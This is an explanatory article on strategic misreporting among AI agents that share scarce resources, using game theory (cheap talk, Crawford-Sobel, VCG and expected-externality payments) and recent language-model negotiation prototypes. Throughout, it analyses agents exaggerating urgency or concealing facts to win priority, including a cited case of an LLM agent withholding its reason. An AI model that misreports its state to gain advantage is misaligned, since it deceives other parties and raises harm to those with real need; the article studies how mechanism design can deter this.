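# Strategic misreporting when AI agents share private information to avoid harm

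## Private need and the incentive to exaggerate

Strategic misreporting occurs when an agent gives a false, distorted or selectively incomplete report because doing so brings it a better outcome. The problem arises among AI agents that share a scarce resource, such as a road or an airspace, when each knows something the others cannot observe. A self-driving car may be carrying a passenger in labour, or a rescue drone may be the only one on its way to a survivor. If agents share such facts, the one that would suffer most from waiting can go first, which reduces the total harm. But if claiming urgency lets an agent go first, an agent with nothing urgent to do has a reason to make the same claim.

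Economists studied this problem in people and firms long before anyone built a self-driving car. It now matters in engineering too, because researchers have built prototypes in which vehicles decide who goes first by exchanging messages in ordinary English.

### Two vehicles at a crossing

Two automated vehicles reach a crossing at the same moment, and one must give way. A vehicle's need is the harm that giving way would cause to it or the people it serves. Need is low (1 unit of harm) on an ordinary trip and high (10 units) if someone on board must get to a hospital. Each vehicle has high need with probability 0.2 and low need otherwise, independently of the other. Each can observe its own need but not the other's, so need is a private state.

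If the vehicles exchange no messages and toss a coin for priority (the right to go first), the loser's average need is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10, so the expected harm is 2.8 per encounter.

Now let each vehicle send a report, "low" or "high". A vehicle that reports high goes ahead of one that reports low, and a coin settles ties. If both tell the truth, there are three cases:

- Both have low need (probability 0.64), and the one that waits suffers 1.
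- One has high need and the other low (0.32). The low-need vehicle waits and suffers 1.
- Both have high need (0.04), and the one that waits suffers 10.

The expected harm is 0.64 + 0.32 + 0.40 = 1.36, a little under half of what the coin alone produces. No rule can do better, because one vehicle has to wait and it is always the one for which waiting does less harm.

A low-need vehicle facing an honest counterpart can reduce its expected harm by exaggerating its need. If it reports truthfully, it waits half the time for another low-need vehicle and every time for a high-need one, so its expected harm is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. If it reports high need, it never waits for a low-need vehicle and waits half the time for a high-need one, so its expected harm falls by 0.5, to 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

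Lying saves a low-need vehicle exactly as much when the other vehicle lies too. Switching its report from "low" to "high" raises its chance of going first from one half to one if the other reports "low", and from zero to one half if the other reports "high". The increase is one half in both cases, so every low-need vehicle does best to report "high", whatever it believes about the other. High-need vehicles report "high" anyway. The reports then carry no information, a coin flip decides every encounter, and the expected harm returns to 2.8.

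Game theorists call this outcome an equilibrium because no agent gains by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. A vehicle that went back to honesty on its own would wait more often. The vehicles have mixed motives, meaning that some of their goals are shared and others are opposed. Both want to avoid a collision and both want the crossing to work, so they compete only over who waits.

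| Behaviour | Expected harm per encounter | Expected harm to a low-need vehicle | Expected harm to a high-need vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reports, coin toss | 2.8 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Both report truthfully | 1.36 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Both always report high | 2.8 | 0.5 | 5 |

When everyone exaggerates, high-need vehicles bear the whole loss, while low-need vehicles do slightly better because they no longer have to let urgent traffic through. An owner who does not yet know whether tomorrow's trip will be urgent should prefer that everyone report honestly, since a vehicle's average harm across both kinds of trip is 0.68 under truthful reports and 1.4 under universal exaggeration. All owners could therefore sincerely agree in advance to an honesty rule, but each vehicle would have a reason to break it on four trips out of five.

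If one vehicle always reports high need and the other reports honestly, the expected harm is 2.08, and half the benefit of communication is lost. On a low-need trip, exaggerating reduces the first vehicle's harm by 0.5 and raises the honest vehicle's by 1.4.

### What a rule can do with reports alone

A mechanism is a rule that turns the agents' reports into a decision, and sometimes into payments or penalties. A simple example is "high goes before low, and a coin flip settles ties." A mechanism is incentive compatible if each agent does best by reporting truthfully, and this one is not incentive compatible.

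A cleverer rule for awarding priority would not help if it still used only the two reports. Averaging over what the other vehicle might report, a low-need vehicle will tell the truth only if reporting "low" gives it at least as good a chance of going first as reporting "high", and a high-need vehicle will do so only if "high" gives it at least as good a chance as "low". Both conditions hold only when the two chances are equal, and then a vehicle's report does not affect its chance of going first. Each vehicle therefore waits with some fixed probability, the one that waits has an average need of 2.8, and the expected harm is again 2.8.

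*SPARCAS* (2019), which designs a collision-avoidance scheme for independently controlled robots, identifies the same problem from general theory. Each robot announces its position, its next move and how much it values that move, and strategic robots "will overbid" to improve their chance of priority. Without a way to penalise overbids, only degenerate mechanisms are truthful, such as a "dictatorship" that always gives one pre-selected agent its preferred outcome. At the crossing, a dictatorship would let the same vehicle through every time.

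The obstacle is less severe when the private fact has physical limits. In *Reliable Intersection Control in Non-cooperative Environments*, Sayin, Lin and colleagues (2018) studied vehicles that report a passing time to an intersection manager, which allocates the crossing first come, first served. They worked out the equilibria for every scenario in their model and described a strategy-proof mechanism, one that leaves vehicles no incentive to misreport their times. A vehicle cannot use a slot that falls before it can reach the crossing, but no similar limit applies to a claim that a car is carrying a sick passenger. Designers have four candidate remedies for making that kind of claim believable: talk itself under the right conditions, payments, rationed claims and evidence.

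### Exaggeration, concealment and honest error

The low-need vehicle exaggerates when it falsely reports high need to gain priority. An agent can also mislead without saying anything false. For example, a car might truthfully report that its passenger has a hospital appointment but omit that the appointment is three hours away. This concealment is harder to condemn outright, because an agent may have a good reason to withhold a fact.

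*Trilemma* (2026) studies how language-model agents, which are large language models that act towards a goal and exchange messages in ordinary language, choose between honesty, confidentiality and completing their task. In one case, two agents working for colleagues named Alice and Carol had both claimed a task that had room for only one data scientist. Alice's agent told Carol's that it had a "firm personal reason" for refusing the other task, which it would not "dress up as a scheduling preference", and that its position was not negotiable. Alice's agent did not lie, and it said that it was holding something back, but Carol's agent could not judge whether the reason outweighed Carol's own. In both of the runs that the study compares, the other task ended up without a data scientist.

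A report can also be false because of an honest error. A car may misread a passenger's distress, or a drone may misjudge how long its battery will last, even though nobody stands to gain from the mistake. Such errors do limited damage. If both vehicles at the crossing are honest but each misjudges its own need one time in ten, the expected harm rises from 1.36 to about 1.65. This preserves four-fifths of the benefit of communicating, all of which is lost when both vehicles exaggerate.

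An honest mistake and a lie can look the same to whoever receives the report. *Secure Coordination for Vertiport Sequencing in Advanced Air Mobility* (Im, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for small aircraft approaching a shared landing site. Each aircraft reports its estimated arrival time, and a coordinator uses the reports to set the landing order. An aircraft that reports too early a time can move up the queue and push others back. The coordinator also has its own estimate from surveillance, but a lie that falls within that estimate's margin of error may pass for the truth.

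Im and colleagues simulated five aircraft, two of which might misreport, under four kinds of behaviour. Self-interested aircraft chose the false time that brought their own landing slot closest to their plan. Malicious aircraft chose false times to disrupt the overall schedule. The other two kinds reported honestly or with random deviations. A cautious coordinator, which gave less weight to reports it had reason to distrust, cut the cost of malicious reporting by roughly 19 to 26 per cent compared with one that took every report at face value. When every aircraft was honest, the same caution raised costs by 5 to 11 per cent. Whether caution is worthwhile therefore depends on how common each kind of false report is.

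### Whose interest the agent serves

The crossing calculation assumes that each vehicle aims only to minimize its own delay. A machine has that goal only if someone gives it that goal, and whether it has an incentive to lie can depend on who set the goal.

If both vehicles belong to one fleet and the operator bears the cost of every delay, they have no reason to deceive each other. The operator wants to minimize the total harm, and truthful reports achieve that. If each vehicle serves a private owner who wants to get home, the incentive to exaggerate returns. Mariani, Cabri and Zambonelli (2020), in *Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles*, divide the field along these lines. Private cars looking for parking compete, while cars of one fleet gain by sharing out the spaces. They class crossing an intersection as competitive. They class merging onto a motorway as mostly cooperative, because the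 vehicles' common interest in not crashing dominates, but it too becomes competitive when heavy traffic leaves little space.

An agent that learns by trial and error is also trained to increase a score, its reward, which may match neither its owner's wishes nor its operator's. *CoopReflect* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated vehicles that talk to each other in English and discuss their failures after each episode. A vehicle scores +1 for reaching its destination in time, −1 for a collision and 0 for standing still until time runs out. Training aims to maximise the sum of these scores across the group, and the problem definition assumes that the vehicles "implicitly aim to help each other". In a highway-merging scenario, the collision rate was 7 per cent for agents trained this way and 67 per cent for agents that talked but did not learn. However, a short delay within the time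 limit does not lower a vehicle's score, and no vehicle has more at stake in a delay than another. The experiment therefore shows that language models can learn to coordinate through talk, but not whether they would stay truthful if waiting lowered their reward.

Other designers give their agents selfish goals but assume they report honestly. *FACA* (2025), a collision-avoidance method for robots with changing priorities, describes its robots as self-interested yet "cooperative in the sense that they share information honestly". These two assumptions conflict in the two-vehicle example. A robot that optimises its own objective will overstate its priority if doing so wins the right of way, unless something in its design or surroundings prevents it.

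### Prototypes that negotiate in language

Mariani and colleagues had already described, as a concept, vehicles that argue with each other to get across an intersection. In their example, a southbound car argues that its trip is urgent and persuades a car on the crossing road to turn right instead. Large language models have since made it possible to build such vehicles, at least in simulation.

*GameChat* (Mahadevan, Zhang and Chandra, 2025) comes closest to the two-vehicle example. Its robots meet in tight spaces without knowing each other's priorities, and they block each other if they can't communicate. When they can, they talk until they agree on an order, and the robot with the more urgent task goes first. Each robot's priority depends on its task, which is private, so the robots have to rely on what they tell each other.

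CoLMDriver, another prototype from 2025, feeds the agreement its vehicles negotiate into a module that plans their paths and controls them. Its negotiation prompt lets vehicles with "special circumstances" pass first. A successor, *CoLMIN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), has the vehicles propose several joint plans in each round, for up to three rounds. An evaluator scores every plan, weighting safety at 0.5, efficiency at 0.2 and consensus, meaning the vehicles' willingness to carry out the plan, at 0.3. At simulated intersections with pedestrians and cyclists, the newer system completed 53 per cent of tasks without any penalty, compared with 44 per cent for CoLMDriver.

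None of the three scores measures whether a vehicle's stated reason for going first is true. The software computes safety and efficiency from the planned paths, and a language model judges consensus. This does no harm in the simulation, because the system is designed to maximize the total performance of all vehicles. It would matter on a road where cars from rival makers each put their own passengers first. Another module in the newer system detects vehicles that repeat the same proposal or depart from the emerging agreement, and treats this as overconfidence that advice can correct. But for a self-interested vehicle, refusing to compromise can be a sound bargaining tactic, and advice would not change that.

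Engineers have so far concentrated on other obstacles. The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) says that language-based systems make a vehicle's intentions easier to inspect, but that deployment still requires a shared picture of the situation, aligned timing, a reliable link to the vehicle's controls, and safety checks. Speed has also been a problem. The large models that Cui and colleagues used needed about ten seconds per decision, while the simulated traffic required one every half second. A small model trained to imitate them answered in under half a second.

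Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Vehicles Should be Connected with Natural Language*, make the fullest case for letting cars talk, and their sample messages include claims of private need. One car asks for the next right turn because of a "medical emergency", and another warns that it cannot brake hard because it is carrying fragile cargo. Other vehicles would adjust their plans to make room. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who speaks the language could manipulate the system, but largely leave the solution to future research. They suggest imitating human habits of trust, so that a vehicle follows instructions from a person in police uniform with a valid licence and ignores those from a five-year-old. This would help against impostors and other attackers, whom experiments on language-based driving have begun to study, but would do little about the low-need vehicle at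 the crossing, which can have a valid licence and a healthy passenger and still announce a medical emergency.

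## Theory: what claims without cost or proof can convey

A vehicle that reports "high" at the crossing gives up nothing to send the message and commits itself to nothing, and nobody can check the report. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk. Every low-need vehicle at the crossing gains by lying, but Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that cheap talk between self-interested agents is not always worthless. Listeners act on what they hear, and a listener with a false belief may do something that the liar dislikes too. How much a speaker can convey depends on how far its interests overlap with the listener's.

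### When interests partly overlap

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model of communication between parties whose interests partly overlap. For example, a drone might request time at a shared charging station. Only the drone knows its need, t, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The drone sends a message, and the station's coordinator then chooses a priority level, y.

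The coordinator wants priority y to match need t, so its loss is (y − t)². The drone wants a little more priority than its need warrants, so its loss is (y − t − b)², where b is a fixed bias that both sides know. The drone doesn't want unlimited priority, because it can't do its work while charging.

Suppose b is 0.1 and the coordinator believes every number it receives. A drone with need 0.5 will then report 0.6. If the coordinator learns to subtract 0.1, the drone will report 0.7, and it can offset any larger discount in the same way. As Farrell and Rabin point out, this argument only rules out precise messages. If the coordinator recognises just a few vague ones, the smallest available exaggeration may be too large to benefit the drone.

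Let there be two messages, "below a" and "above a". On hearing "below a", the coordinator knows only that need lies between 0 and a, so its best choice is the midpoint, a/2. On hearing "above a", it chooses (1 + a)/2. The cut-off holds only if a drone with need exactly a is indifferent between the two, so the priority it wants, a + b, must lie halfway between them:

a + b = ½ × [a/2 + (1 + a)/2] = (1 + 2a)/4, which gives a = ½ − 2b.

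With b = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3, and the drone receives a priority of either 0.15 or 0.65. A drone with need 0.2 wants a priority of 0.3. It would get 0.15 too little by reporting honestly and 0.35 too much by lying, so it tells the truth. A drone with need 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both priorities.

The same reasoning covers any number of messages. The drone must be indifferent at every boundary, so each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. If the shortest interval has length L, then N intervals have a total length of NL + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since L must be positive, N messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1. With b = 0.1, the left side is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so the drone can convey only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3".

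| Bias b | Distinguishable messages | Boundaries between them | Share of the coordinator's uncertainty (variance) removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

Claims of low need are more precise than claims of high need. "Below 0.3" narrows the possibilities to less than a third of the range, while "above 0.3" covers everything from moderate to extreme need. A drone in extreme need therefore can't distinguish itself from one in moderate need by its claim alone.

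At b = 0.25 even the two-message arrangement fails. For any cut-off a, the point halfway between the two priorities is 0.25 + a/2, but a drone with need a wants 0.25 + a, which is higher. That drone would claim to be above the cut-off, and so would those just below it. Lowering the cut-off to include them creates the same problem at the new cut-off, until no drone is left to send the lower message. The drone and the coordinator still agree about a good deal, since a drone with no need wants a priority of 0.25 and would dislike getting 1, but this overlap of interests is too small to support any communication.

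The limit comes from the agents' goals, so better messaging technology doesn't lift it. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, makes this point about trained agents, which leave the extra capacity of a wider channel unused in equilibrium. The exact numbers depend on assuming uniform need and squared losses, but Crawford and Sobel showed for a much broader class of preferences that the speaker reveals only which interval contains the truth. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found and repaired errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem still holds.

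The drone is itself worse off because its reports aren't credible. With b = 0.1 and two messages, its average loss is about 0.041. If it could commit to reporting its exact need, it would always get a priority 0.1 lower than it wants, and its loss would be only 0.01. The vehicle owners were in the same position, since they too would choose an honesty rule before they knew their need.

### Messages that everyone ignores

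An equilibrium in which messages carry no information, which game theorists call babbling, exists at every level of bias, including zero. If the coordinator ignores the drone's messages, the drone has no reason not to send noise, and if the drone sends noise, the coordinator is right to ignore it.

When interests overlap, an informative equilibrium can exist alongside the babbling one, and equilibrium analysis alone doesn't determine which will occur. Crawford and Sobel showed, under some further assumptions, that both sides do best on average in the equilibrium with the most messages. Farrell and Rabin add that people who share a language rarely babble without cause. Listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" On this view, communication can fail because listeners don't believe the speaker, but not because they don't understand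 her. Language-model agents also start with a shared language, but agents that must invent their signals during training can settle into babbling even when they have the same goal.

In Farrell and Rabin's account, shared language doesn't always bring out the truth. In one of their examples, a worker named Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. If the firm learned the answer, it would hire her for that task, but she would rather have it hire her as a manager, at higher pay, for knowing what it doesn't. She reveals the answer in one equilibrium, but only because the firm treats everything she says, even "I refuse to tell you," as naming one of the tasks. If the firm can understand a refusal as a refusal, she declines to answer. An agent that gains by keeping its private state to itself would likewise withhold it, and a richer language makes that easier.

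### Why the two-vehicle contest is worse

A vehicle at the crossing always prefers more priority to less. The drone with need 0.2 stayed honest because the next higher message would have gotten it more than it wanted, but a vehicle wants to go first whether its need is low or high. Its wishes don't depend on its need, so the bias in Crawford and Sobel's model has no counterpart here.

Farrell and Rabin illustrate the difference with two versions of another job interview. A firm wants to give Sally a demanding job if her ability is high and an easier one if it is low, but only Sally knows her ability. In the first version, the easy job would bore her if her ability is high and the demanding job would overwhelm her if it is low, so she tells the truth and the firm believes her. In the second, the demanding job pays better and the firm can't easily monitor her work, so she wants that job whatever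 her ability, and nothing she says about her ability is informative. Farrell and Rabin call a claim self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when, and only when, it is true. "My ability is high" is self-signalling in the first version but not in the second, and "my need is high" is not self-signalling at the crossing.

So no costless message can separate high-need vehicles from low-need ones. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) formalizes this argument for a conflict in which one side tries to reassure the other. Every type of sender wants the receiver to cooperate, and every equilibrium of the kind studied is babbling, meaning that messages convey no information. Even a tiny cost of sending a message restores some information if the cost differs between types in the right way.

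A coordinator could also make talk informative by changing how it responds. If reporting a medical emergency got a car through the crossing but also routed it straight to a hospital, a commuter would have little reason to make the claim, while a car carrying a patient would lose nothing. The crossing would then resemble the first version of Sally's interview. Few kinds of need allow this. Couriers with urgent parcels and couriers with ordinary ones all want to reach the next address sooner, so no destination would suit only those telling the truth.

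### Announcements of intention

Vehicles can also tell each other what they are about to do. At a crossing, a message such as "I will brake" is more reliable than a claim about a passenger because a crash would be bad for both vehicles, even though the sender can still change its plan.

For announcements of this kind, Farrell and Rabin also ask whether the announcement is self-committing, meaning that the speaker does best by carrying it out if the listener believes it. If a vehicle announces that it will brake and the other vehicle believes this, the other will drive on, and the first then does best to brake. The announcement is also self-signalling, because the vehicle benefits from being believed only if it plans to brake. Being believed then avoids the risk that both stop and lose time, whereas if it planned to drive on, being believed would bring the other vehicle into its path.

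"I will go" passes the same two tests, but both vehicles may announce it. Each message would be credible alone, but together they don't settle which vehicle goes first. Farrell and Rabin compare this to two pedestrians who keep stepping aside in the same direction. More rounds of talk can help, although each side has a reason to hold out for its preferred outcome, and the delay may use up much of what agreement would gain. They also cite a result by Rabin that limits the possible loss. With enough rounds, each player can expect at least what it would get in the outcome the other prefers, because it can always give in. A vehicle at the crossing can therefore expect to do at least as well as if it waited and avoided a crash.

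In such a case, a fixed convention such as "give way to the right" can work better than talk, because it prevents both the crash and the stand-off without any messages. But the convention doesn't take need into account, so it is no better than a coin toss at letting the agent with the greater need go first. Announcements of intention have the same limit, since they can help agents carry out a decision about who goes first but don't reveal whose need is greater.

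The two kinds of message are easy to confuse in ordinary language. Gao and colleagues' car warned that it could not brake hard because of fragile cargo, which seemed to describe its driving. If the car is only announcing that it won't brake, the other driver can believe it for the reasons above. If it uses the cargo to justify going first in general, it is making a claim about its private state, which a car without cargo could also make.

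Promises of joint effort are less credible. In an example Farrell and Rabin take from the game theorist Robert Aumann, two hunters must each choose between stag and rabbits. Both get 9 if they hunt stag together and 7 if they both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, she gets 0, while the other gets 8 because she has no competition for the rabbits. "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, because a hunter who expects the other to join her does best by hunting stag. But it isn't self-signalling, because a hunter who plans to catch rabbits also wants the other to hunt stag, which raises her own return from 7 to 8. Aumann concluded that talk would achieve nothing here. Farrell and Rabin find his argument forceful but suspect that talk would still help a good deal. The same doubt could apply to two rescue robots choosing between lifting debris together and searching separately, if each would search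 better when the other isn't searching.

### Units that must act together

Many situations fall between the pure contest at the crossing and the pure wish to avoid a crash: agents need to act alike but disagree about how. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, model this for the divisions of a company. The same mathematics applies to two trucks travelling in convoy. Each truck has a privately known best speed that depends on its load. Its loss is the square of the gap between its actual speed and its best one, plus δ times the square of the gap between the two trucks' speeds, where δ measures how much coordination matters.

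Each truck puts a weight λ on its own losses and 1 − λ on the other's, where λ lies between one half (no favouritism) and 1 (complete selfishness). The trucks can either exchange messages and then each choose a speed, or report to a centre that sets both speeds to minimise total losses. The centre can't commit in advance to a rule for using the reports, and nobody can make payments, so communication is cheap talk in both arrangements.

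Both arrangements lead to exaggeration. The centre counts the coordination losses of both trucks, so it pulls each one closer to the other's speed than that truck would like. A truck that wants to go faster than average therefore overstates how much faster. When the trucks decide for themselves, each leans towards its own best speed, and its partner overstates to make it move further. A truck whose best speed is x above average would like the listener to believe (1 + β)x, where β is:

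- (2λ − 1)δ / (λ + δ) when it reports to the centre
- (2λ − 1)(λ + δ) / (λ(1 − λ) + δ) when it talks to the other truck

As in Crawford and Sobel's model, the trucks can convey only intervals. But a truck whose best speed is exactly average has no reason to lie, so the intervals can be arbitrarily narrow near the average and widen towards the extremes. In the most informative equilibrium, a share β / (3 + 4β) of the listener's uncertainty remains. The table applies these formulas to trucks that care three times as much about their own losses as about each other's (λ = 0.75).

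| Importance of coordination, δ | Overstatement to the centre | Uncertainty left at the centre | Overstatement to the other truck | Uncertainty left with the other truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 13% | 3.6% | 114% | 15.1% |
| 1 | 29% | 6.9% | 74% | 12.4% |
| 4 | 42% | 9.0% | 57% | 10.8% |
| Without limit | 50% | 10.0% | 50% | 10.0% |

As coordination becomes more important, the trucks report more honestly to each other and less honestly to the centre. A truck that badly needs to match its partner gives more weight to its partner's report, so the partner gains less by overstating. The centre, however, pushes both speeds towards a compromise, which makes it less responsive to each truck's report, and the trucks exaggerate more to make up for it. The centre still learns more than the trucks learn from each other, because it weighs both trucks' interests, but its advantage shrinks towards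 zero.

Better information at the centre doesn't always produce better decisions. Alonso and colleagues found that letting units decide for themselves gives better overall results, however important coordination is, if each unit's weight on its own results is below 17/28 (about 61 per cent). The centre does better only when the units are fairly selfish and coordination matters a great deal.

This result depends on compromise being possible. Two trucks can agree on a speed between the ones they prefer, but when two vehicles meet at a crossing, one must go first. Making a crash there more harmful would not make the vehicles more honest, because the coin toss that settles ties already prevents the crash and a low-need vehicle still saves 0.5 by lying.

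### Networks and trusting listeners

With more than two agents, honesty also depends on who hears what. *Who Says What* (Bhowmik, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) studies players who each hold one piece of information about a shared state of the world. Each wants its action to match the state plus a personal bias and to stay close to its neighbours' actions. If two such players differ in bias by 0.1 and give coordination the same weight as accuracy, the wish to coordinate makes each a little more honest, so it can convey three distinct messages, compared with two for the drone.

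When everyone in a larger group hears every message, how much a player can convey depends on the sum of the differences between its bias and each of the others'. Suppose three players have biases of 0, 0 and 0.3. The two with the same bias could tell each other everything in private, but in public each can convey only two messages because the third player is listening. A player whose bias is exactly midway between the other two can be as precise as it likes, because its reasons to overstate and understate cancel out.

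Identical goals don't guarantee honesty if some players can't hear the others. In Bhowmik and colleagues' star network, two outer players talk only to a central one. The centre responds less to one outer player's report so that its action stays close to that of the other, who hasn't heard the report. With equal biases, their equations imply that an outer player would like the centre to believe that player's information is two-thirds further from the average than it is. *Truthful Communication and Exclusive Information Clubs* (Pin, 2026) finds that nobody gains by distorting reports in groups where every member is linked to every other, because all see the same reports and choose the same action. Members of such groups want to be accurate and to match each other, whereas vehicles at the crossing compete for a scarce resource, so linking every vehicle to every other would not remove the reason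 to lie.

Speakers may also exaggerate more when listeners give their reports less weight. Munif, Couthures and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Induced Strategic Communication in Opinion Dynamics*, model agents with opinions between −1 and 1, each trying to pull its audience towards its own view. If every listener gives the speaker's message a weight of one half when updating, the speaker wants them to believe its opinion is twice as strong as it is, and at a weight of one quarter, four times as strong. Discounting reports to correct for exaggeration can therefore encourage more of it. Any coordinator that gives suspect reports less weight, as the cautious one in Im and colleagues' landing simulation did, runs this risk if the senders learn to expect it.

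Munif and colleagues contrast naive listeners, who take reports at face value, with listeners who allow for the speaker's motives. With an exaggeration factor of four, a speaker facing naive listeners reports an opinion of 0.1 as 0.4, and any opinion above 0.25 as 1, the top of the scale. Listeners who allow for the speaker's motives learn only an interval that contains the opinion. When the incentive to exaggerate is strong, they learn only whether the opinion is positive or negative.

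Bhowmik and colleagues also consider naive listeners. If lying carries no penalty, a speaker reports truthfully to such a listener only if an honest report would lead the listener to take the action the speaker expects to take itself. The speaker overstates if honesty would lead the listener to do too little, and understates if it would lead the listener to do too much. The more strongly the listener responds to reports, the more tempting it is to mislead.

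A trusting listener can do better than a wary one. If the charging coordinator believed every number, a drone with a bias of 0.1 would add 0.1 to its need, up to the maximum of 1. The coordinator's average squared error would be about 0.009, compared with 0.031 when it is wary and learns only whether the need is above or below 0.3. Even at a bias of 0.25, where a wary coordinator learns nothing and has an error of 0.083, a trusting one would have an error of 0.052. The advantage of trust disappears only at a bias of about a third. This advantage may partly explain why communication among people often works better than the theory predicts. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) notes in its review of experiments that senders tend to reveal more than they should in equilibrium and receivers often trust them too much.

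At the crossing, trusting reports has no such benefit. If both vehicles exaggerate, believing their reports is no better than ignoring them. If only one exaggerates, its average harm is 0.28 per encounter and the honest vehicle's is 1.8. The honest vehicle would suffer less harm on average under a coin toss.

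## Theory: payments and other costs that make truthful claims worthwhile

A low-need vehicle at the crossing lies because a false claim saves it 0.5 units of harm and costs it nothing. If claiming high need cost more than 0.5, the vehicle would be better off telling the truth. Economists have found several ways to set such a charge, and much of the difficulty is in deciding what to do with the money collected. The calculations here measure money in units of harm, so an owner would pay 1 to avoid 1 unit of harm. At first, they assume this rate is the same for every owner.

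### Paying for the harm imposed on others

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule picks the outcome with the least total reported harm and charges each agent for the harm its presence causes the others. At the crossing, either vehicle would drive straight through if the other were absent. The vehicle that passes therefore pays an amount equal to the other's reported need, and the one that waits pays nothing.

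Suppose the other vehicle is honest. A truthful low-need vehicle either waits and suffers 1, or passes ahead of another low-need vehicle and pays 1, so its expected cost is 1.0. If it lies, there are two cases:

- The other vehicle has low need (probability 0.8). The liar passes and pays 1.
- The other vehicle has high need (0.2). The coin either sends the liar through at a price of 10 or leaves it waiting with a harm of 1, which averages 5.5.

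Its expected cost is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5.5 = 1.9. A high-need vehicle has no reason to understate its need either, since its cost is 2.8 if it reports truthfully and 6.4 if it reports "low".

Honesty is a dominant strategy here: it is at least as good as lying, whatever the other vehicle reports. A vehicle's own report affects only whether it passes, while the other vehicle's report sets the price. A truthful vehicle therefore passes only when passing is worth at least the price. This reasoning assumes that an agent counts payments as losses and works out its best report. Researchers have begun to test whether language models do so.

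The drawback is that the payments are large. In every encounter, the vehicle that passes pays an amount equal to the harm the other suffers by waiting, so payments and harm both average 1.36. If the money leaves the pair, their combined harm and payments average 2.72, barely below the 2.8 of a coin toss. Low-need vehicles are worse off than under the coin toss, at 1.0 instead of 0.5. *Redistribution in Public Project Problems via Neural Networks* (2022) warns more generally that large payments under this rule reduce the welfare of the agents it is meant to serve. A city could spend the money on something useful, but the vehicles' owners would still have little reason to prefer the scheme.

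### A flat fee on urgent claims

A simpler rule charges 0.5 for every report of high need. The fee cancels what a low-need vehicle gains by lying, and a slightly higher fee makes lying a net loss. A high-need vehicle saves 5 by reporting "high", so the fee is still worth paying. Each encounter produces 0.4 such reports on average, which adds 0.2 in fees to the harm of 1.36, for a total of 1.56 if the money leaves the pair. This rule costs much less than the VCG rule because two low-need vehicles, the most common pairing, pay nothing when they meet.

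However, whoever sets the fee must do so in advance and needs to know how much harm an ordinary delay causes. If waiting on a low-need trip actually caused 3 units of harm, lying would save 1.5 units, and a fee of 0.5 would not deter it. The VCG rule avoids this problem by calculating prices from the reports.

With two vehicles, the designer does not need to know how common urgent trips are to set the fee, because lying saves 0.5 whatever the other vehicle reports. If three vehicles compete for one place, the saving depends on the other reports. A low-need vehicle saves two-thirds of a unit by lying if both others report "low", half a unit if one does and a third if neither does. If the others are honest, the smallest fee that removes the gain from lying is 0.6 when a fifth of trips are urgent and 0.5 when half are. If need can take many values, the designer has to calculate a schedule of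 fees from the probabilities.

### Returning the money

Giving each vehicle's fee to the other vehicle solves this. What a vehicle receives then depends only on the other's report, so its reason to be honest is unchanged, and the total cost falls back to 1.36. *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) uses language models to design refund rules and likewise requires that no agent's refund depend on its own bid.

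The expected-externality rule, also called AGV after Arrow, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, builds this kind of refund into the price. It charges an agent for the average harm its report causes, given the probabilities, instead of the harm in the particular encounter. A vehicle that reports "low" makes the other wait only in half of the meetings between two low-need vehicles, so the average harm is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Reporting "high" causes an average harm of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8. Each vehicle pays its amount to the other, so if one reports "high" and the other "low", the first pays a net 1.4. If the reports match, the payments cancel. With more agents, each one also pays an equal share of what the others receive. *Truthful Mechanisms for Secure Communication in Wireless Cooperative System* (2013) uses this formula to make the payments sum to zero.

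| Rule | Low need, truthful | Low need, lying | High need, truthful | Total cost to the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.5 | – | 5 | 2.8 |
| VCG, money leaves the pair | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 2.72 |
| Fee of 0.5, money leaves the pair | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.56 |
| Fee of 0.5, paid to the other vehicle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.36 |
| Expected externality | 0.32 | 1.22 | 2.12 | 1.36 |

Under the expected-externality rule, both low-need and high-need vehicles do better than with a coin toss. But the rule needs the right probabilities, and honesty is generally a vehicle's best choice only if the others are honest too. *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* (2026) calls a mechanism "prior-free" if its rules do not depend on such probabilities. The VCG rule is prior-free, unlike the expected-externality rule.

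Green and Laffont proved in 1979 that no rule can always choose the outcome with the least harm, make honesty a dominant strategy and have the payments sum to zero in every case. The theorem applies when the possible valuations are "sufficiently rich", as *Almost Budget Balanced Mechanisms with Scalar Bids* (2016) puts it. The two-level example is too simple for the theorem to apply. In that example, even the VCG payment could go straight to the waiting vehicle without creating a reason to lie.

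That arrangement would fail if need could take any value from 1 to 10. A vehicle with a need of 3 that expects to meet one with a need of at least 9 will wait whether it reports 3 or 8. If the vehicle that goes first pays the waiting vehicle's reported need, the waiting vehicle gains 5 by reporting 8 instead of 3. It therefore exaggerates to get a larger payment, even though it does not want to go first.

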